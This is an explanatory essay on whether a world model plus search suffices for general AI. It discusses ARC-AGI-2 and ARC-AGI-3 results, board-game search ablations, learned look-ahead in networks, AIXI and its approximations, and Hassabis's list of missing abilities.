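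This evidence leaves open whether a search program would be useful on the newer models. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) is more informative because Imbue, an AI developer, ran the same search program on three models. Like AlphaEvolve, the program evolves a population of candidate programs. It scores them mainly by how well they reproduce the examples and runs for at most 16 rounds. Imbue measured the results itself, on the public puzzles.

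| Model | Alone | With search | Share of failures removed | Cost per task with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

The strongest model gained the fewest points from the search, but it had only 11.9 points left to gain, and the search removed more than half of its failures. A better model can therefore make a search more effective even as the gain in points shrinks, as Hassabis expected.

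A better model can also replace the search. Kimi K2.5 with search scored the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. In the leaderboard that Land reproduces, Gemini 3 Flash scored a similar 33.6% on the hidden tasks for $0.23 per task, less than a tenth of what Kimi's search cost. Imbue did not test each model with the same money spent on independent attempts, so the results support using more computation but not using it for search in particular.

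Scores on ARC-AGI-2 are near 95%, which leaves little room to measure what search adds. In its successor, ARC-AGI-3, the system has to learn the rules of small games by playing them. The program around the model still makes a large difference there, but mainly by managing the model's memory. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and close to 100% with a program that also preserved its reasoning.

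### Board games as a controlled case

Commercial models change in many ways at once. In board games, researchers can switch search on and off while everything else stays the same.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network can play chess without searching. They used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. It played by choosing the move with the highest predicted value. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

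The network did not search during play, but everything it learned came from Stockfish's searches. Stockfish took about a twentieth of a second for each of some 15 billion evaluations, or roughly 24 years on one processor. The result shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but it does not show that strong play is possible without using search in training. The network also had weaknesses. For example, its input included only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and lead to a draw.

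A language model can run a tree search itself by writing out the tree. The model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* played considerably better both when it did this and when a separate program ran the search. But it had learned to search this way from examples of written-out trees, in a domain with exact rules. A reasoning model that learns from final answers alone has to find its own way of searching, which may or may not resemble a tree.

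*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2021) tested where MuZero's search helps most. MuZero can use search to produce better targets for training the policy, to choose actions while gathering experience, and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers switched search on and off for each of these uses across eight environments, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board.

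Search helped most during training. In most environments, a trained policy did nearly as well when tested without search, and 9×9 Go was the main exception. Shallow searches were usually as good as deep ones, except in the tasks that needed the most careful reasoning. Searching during the test also did little to help agents in unfamiliar situations, partly because the learned model and value function were unreliable in those situations too. This weakens the case that search will let a language model solve problems well beyond its training.

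These results suggest using search to create training data for language models as well as to answer questions. Wei and colleagues describe many systems that train a model on the best reasoning found by search. This worked well for AlphaProof, which had an exact checker, but DeepSeek could not get a similar training loop to work for R1. Once a model has learned what search can find at a given budget, the same search improves its answers less. A fair test of tree search should therefore also count the computation spent on training, especially when the system will answer many questions.

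### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may still look ahead when it runs without a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. The researchers ran the network without its tree search on puzzles in which the best first move depends on a move two turns later.

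When the researchers altered the network's internal signals for the square of that later move in these puzzles, the network became much less likely to find the right first move. Altering the signals for most other squares had little effect. A simple classifier could predict the later move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

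Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar finding in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal state contained signals for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", so the planned ending had shaped the words that led up to it.

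These findings make comparisons with "no search" harder to interpret, because the network already does some of what tree search does. But the plans in both cases were short, a few chess moves or a single line of verse, and neither study found a network systematically comparing many branches as AlphaZero does. A language model does only a fixed amount of computation before each token, so it has to continue longer plans in its written reasoning or leave them to an outside program.

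## Whether a world model and search would be enough

Supporters of combining a world model with search could be claiming that the combination is one possible route to general AI, that every general AI must contain it, or that a system with a good enough world model and search would need nothing else. AlphaProof's success in mathematics makes the first claim more plausible but leaves the other two open.

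In principle, search is not necessary. A machine could behave exactly like a planner by looking up its actions in a table that lists what the planner would choose in every situation it could face. Nobody could build such a table for the real world, so the argument for search is practical. A system has to work out what to do in situations that nobody prepared it for. A reasoning model may be able to do this in its chain of thought, without a separate search program.

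In theory, a world model and search would be enough. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defined an ideal agent that consists of little more than these two parts.

### AIXI

Hutter's agent, AIXI, chooses an action *a*, receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and repeats. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its rule for choosing the action at time *t*:

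aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum is the world model. Each q is a computer program that could be the world: given the agent's actions, it produces exactly the observations and rewards the agent has had so far, followed by one possible future. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight. Simple explanations therefore count most, but every explanation that fits still counts.
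- The square brackets add up the rewards from now until m steps ahead.
- The alternating maximums and sums are the search. At each future step, the agent takes the best action and averages over everything the world might do in response.

Suppose two programs fit everything an agent has seen. The first is 10 bits long and predicts that a lever does nothing. The second is 12 bits long and predicts that the lever gives 3 points per pull. The first program has four times the weight because it is 2 bits shorter, so the agent assigns an 80% probability to the lever being useless. The agent loses 1 point each time it pulls. With one step left, pulling is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points, so the agent leaves the lever alone. With ten steps left, the agent pulls once to find out what the lever does, because it can stop if nothing happens, and this plan is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points.

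AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploration. Its search accounts for what the agent would learn from an action, so the agent explores when the reward it expects to gain from that knowledge exceeds the reward it gives up by exploring.

AIXI's predictions also improve quickly. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the world, AIXI's expected squared prediction errors add up to at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, however long it runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. This guarantee covers only the actions that AIXI takes, so AIXI may stay wrong about the effects of actions it never tries.

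### A version that runs

No computer can run AIXI. A program can approach the right weights but never calculate them exactly, and the search is enormous. With 4 actions and 10 possible responses to each, looking ten steps ahead requires examining 40¹⁰ futures, or about 10 million billion. Hutter nevertheless thought AIXI could serve as a "gold standard" for research on general AI, according to *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010).

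Veness and colleagues, including Hutter and David Silver, built the first practical approximation. They replaced the list of all programs with context tree weighting, which mixes many simple predictors. Each predicts what comes next from the most recent part of the agent's history, and simpler predictors get more weight. They also replaced the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in the tree is a whole history, and the model updates along each imagined future, so the search still accounts for what the agent would learn.

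Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results on several test problems with chance events and hidden information. Their results show that the theory can guide a working design, but the problems were tiny compared with the real world. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) later made it easier for designers to supply background knowledge. In the AlphaZero proposal, that knowledge would come from a large model's training.

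### What the ideal assumes

AIXI's success depends on assumptions that no real system meets. It has unlimited computation, so the time needed to choose an action doesn't matter, whereas a robot that takes too long to choose may drop a cup it is holding. It also receives a reward from its environment after every action, so nobody has to work out how to state the goal.

AIXI is also separate from the world it models. It sends out actions and receives observations, but nothing in the world can affect its calculations. Because AIXI is not computable, none of the programs it considers can contain an exact copy of it. A household robot, however, plans on a computer inside the house, which runs on a battery and which someone may unplug. The robot therefore has to treat its own thinking as part of the world, and as something that can fail.

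However, AIXI also remembers everything that has happened to it and revises its predictions after every observation, which the phrase "world model and search" can obscure. In theory, therefore, search is sufficient with a model that never stops learning, but current large models do not learn continually.

### What Hassabis says is missing

In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that general AI probably still needed continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take in at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. Business Standard reported that in New Delhi the next month he added consistency and the ability to ask original questions.

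Continual learning means learning from experience after release. Hassabis said in the same talk that current models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer (2026). The best argument that continual learning needs no new mechanism comes from AIXI, whose formula never changes and which learns only because its history grows. A language model with fixed weights can likewise act differently after reading its own notes, so a long enough record might be all it needs to keep learning.

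But AIXI reconsiders its whole history at every step, which takes more computation than any real system has. Notes are also a poor substitute for some kinds of learning. A violinist gains a skill from a year of practice, but reading a diary of the practice sessions wouldn't give anyone else that skill. Hassabis would like the model itself to change with use. As an example of how this might work, he cited AlphaZero's training, in which the program kept building on what it already knew. He said nobody had yet solved this problem for large models. More search can't add facts the system has never observed, but it could supply better training targets, as it did for AlphaZero.

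Memory looks more like an engineering problem, because an ordinary program can store notes and retrieve them. Hassabis wants systems to keep only what is important, as he thinks the brain does. But a system often has to decide what to keep before it knows what is important. A doctor may write down a patient's fever but leave out a remark about a holiday in the tropics that proves vital to the diagnosis a week later. A better world model would help, because it could predict which facts are likely to matter.

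A model lacks consistency if it wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and then gets an elementary question wrong because of how someone phrased it. Sampling more answers helps if the mistakes are random, but not if the model misreads that phrasing every time. The benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a deeper explanation: reasoning models are reliable only in fields that their training covered well and that provide exact feedback, while human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. This overstates the difference, because people also reason better about subjects they know. But if the explanation is broadly right, more training will make models reliable one field at a time, and they will remain unreliable in any field that nobody thought to include.

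Asking original questions is the hardest item on the list. Hassabis considers it much harder to find the right question than to solve a conjecture, and he wants a system that could invent a game as deep as Go. Search could help find deep games. A program could generate thousands of sets of rules, train an AlphaZero-style player on each, and keep the games in which the players improve for a long time, which would be a reasonable measure of depth. But Hassabis also wants the game to be elegant and worthy of study, and people may need years of play to decide that. A model might learn to predict their judgment from games they already admire, although its predictions would be least reliable for a new kind of game.

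### Planning at several levels

The remaining item is long-range planning. Hassabis says that current systems can plan over short periods but not over long ones the way people do. Solving this with more search would take a lot of computation, because each additional step multiplies the number of possible plans. People avoid much of this search by planning at several levels of detail.

Suppose someone in Leeds has to get to a wedding in Lisbon, and the journey involves 12 decisions with four options each. There are 4¹², or about 17 million, complete plans. The traveller can instead divide the journey into three stages: getting to the airport, flying, and getting from Lisbon airport to the church. With four broad options for each stage, there are 64 outlines to compare. Each stage of the chosen outline then involves four detailed decisions, which give 256 possible plans for that stage. In total,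 the traveller compares 64 + 3 × 256 = 832 outlines and stage plans.

The outline also makes surprises easier to handle. If the train to the airport doesn't run, the traveller takes a bus and keeps the rest of the plan. The traveller has to go back to the outline only after a serious failure, such as missing the flight.

To compare outlines, the traveller needs a world model that works at the same level. It must predict that the Friday evening flight lands at about midnight, but not who will sit in row 12. The stages must also be nearly independent, so that the best choice for one doesn't ruin the next, as it would if the evening flight were the cheapest but landed after the last train into the city. A good outline therefore leaves out almost every detail but keeps the time of the last train.

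Language models have an advantage in dividing tasks into stages, because people have written many outlines for journeys, experiments and building projects. The case for a new mechanism depends on tasks for which nobody has written an outline. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 both relied on people to divide up their tasks. A longer search within one level of planning cannot find a useful set of stages unless something also proposes new levels and tests whether they work.

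### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests several of these abilities together. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys and an undo button, or click any cell. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public and the rest are private and harder. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers considered including it only if at least two of them finished every level.

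Exploring at random rarely works, because the designers set a limit of one win in 10,000 attempts for a random player, except on some opening levels. A program could instead keep a map of every state it has reached and work through the actions it hasn't tried. A preview of the benchmark allowed such programs up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The full version penalises this approach, because it counts every action in the game against the player but doesn't count thinking.

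A good player therefore chooses actions that help it tell which explanation is right. If pressing a key moved a blue square to the right, the key may move only that square or everything blue. Pressing it again when a second blue object is on the screen will show which.

The score for a completed level is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The number of human actions comes from one of the better human players, and an AI that uses fewer gets a small bonus. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. Suppose a model matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, then gets stuck. It has finished three of the five levels but scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%, so a low score can hide some progress.

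The claim that humans solve every game also needs qualification, because OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Set-up | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official at the time | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | Official at the time | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Official at the time | 30.16% |
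| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Not stated | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Not stated | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | Not stated | 100% |

The last three scores come from ARC Prize's results page. Skill at the older, static puzzles didn't guarantee success. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but less than 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

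The early failures were mostly failures to learn the rules. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises ARC Prize's study of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some attempts, the model noticed what an action did but didn't work out the general rule. In others, it mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped on the next.

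The main obstacle for models in ARC Prize's games had been learning a world model, not searching it for a plan. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

Some of the human advantage may also have come from eyesight. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The translation was imperfect, because some of the original puzzles are spatial.

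Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This evidence doesn't show what Anthropic trained on, but it is a reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-3 scores measure only general learning.

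### What the gap between harnesses shows

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a harness determines what a model remembers, and may also give it tools, organise its planning and control how often it is called. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

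OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that a model's score can depend on how much of its earlier work it keeps. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

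With GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize compared the two harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, perhaps because the model could work out again what it had lost, though the first row is an exception. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

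The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games and no tree search, although TNW's title suggests that the harness deserves the credit. The adapter differs in this way from the hand-built harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The same Astra model played under both of ARC Prize's harnesses, so it could already learn the games but needed a memory to use what it learned. For tasks of this length, better memory did not require a new kind of model. But people finish most of the games within minutes, so the result is little evidence of whether summaries would preserve the right details over months of work.

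### Agents that write their own world model

Several ARC-AGI-3 agents use an explicit world model and search. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that writes its current theory of the game as a Python program. As in Dainese and colleagues' method, the agent checks the program against recorded actions, corrects it and plans with it. But it has to collect those records itself by playing, and it is repeatedly prompted to replace special cases in the program with simpler general rules.

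This simplification is a practical counterpart to AIXI's preference for short programs. Many theories fit a short record, and a simple one is more likely to still be correct on the next level.

Rodionov tested how much each part of the method contributes. He compared four agents on the 25 public games, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of effort. The first agent kept its theory of the game as text. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check it against the record. All four could write and run code at any time.

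The agent with every requirement scored highest in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept only text did better than the one that maintained a program without simplifying or checking it. A better model or more effort often made a bigger difference than the choice of agent. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

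Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, and GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the public games, so its developers may have trained it on them. Still, the results suggest that a formal world model with checks is useful, especially for weaker models, and that designers don't need to require a strong model to use one.

Results on the public leaderboard are similarly mixed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents with explicit world models at 100% (Tycho), 99% (Rodionov's earlier agent), 78% (OPINE-World) and 38% (DreamTeam). An agent that kept changes to its weights from one game to the next scored 63%. The developers reported these scores themselves, on public games and with different models, so the differences can't show which design is best. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness and scored 95% on the same games.

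GPT-6 Astra also built such tools without a designer specifying them. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote parsers, models of the games, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it saw. World models and search helped Astra, but as programs it wrote for each game rather than as a fixed structure around it.

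### How the answer depends on the definition

ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's measure of efficiency, GPT-6 Astra met that standard in the games. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is general AI, because the games are short and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals. Efficiency could also be measured in money. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

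OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that a game score does not show whether Astra meets it. A world model and search probably come closest to being enough under this definition, because an employer can set the goals, check much of the work and decide which questions are worth asking. The system would still need a memory that lasts as long as the job, and for many jobs it would also need to learn from experience.

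Hassabis defines general AI more strictly. He told Kantrowitz that it must match the best human scientists and artists, who invent new theories and new kinds of art, and he would also require physical skill. A system that plans perfectly towards goals people give it could still fail this test. Hassabis regards learning as almost the defining feature of general intelligence. By that standard, a large model that stopped learning at release would not qualify, however good the search added to it.
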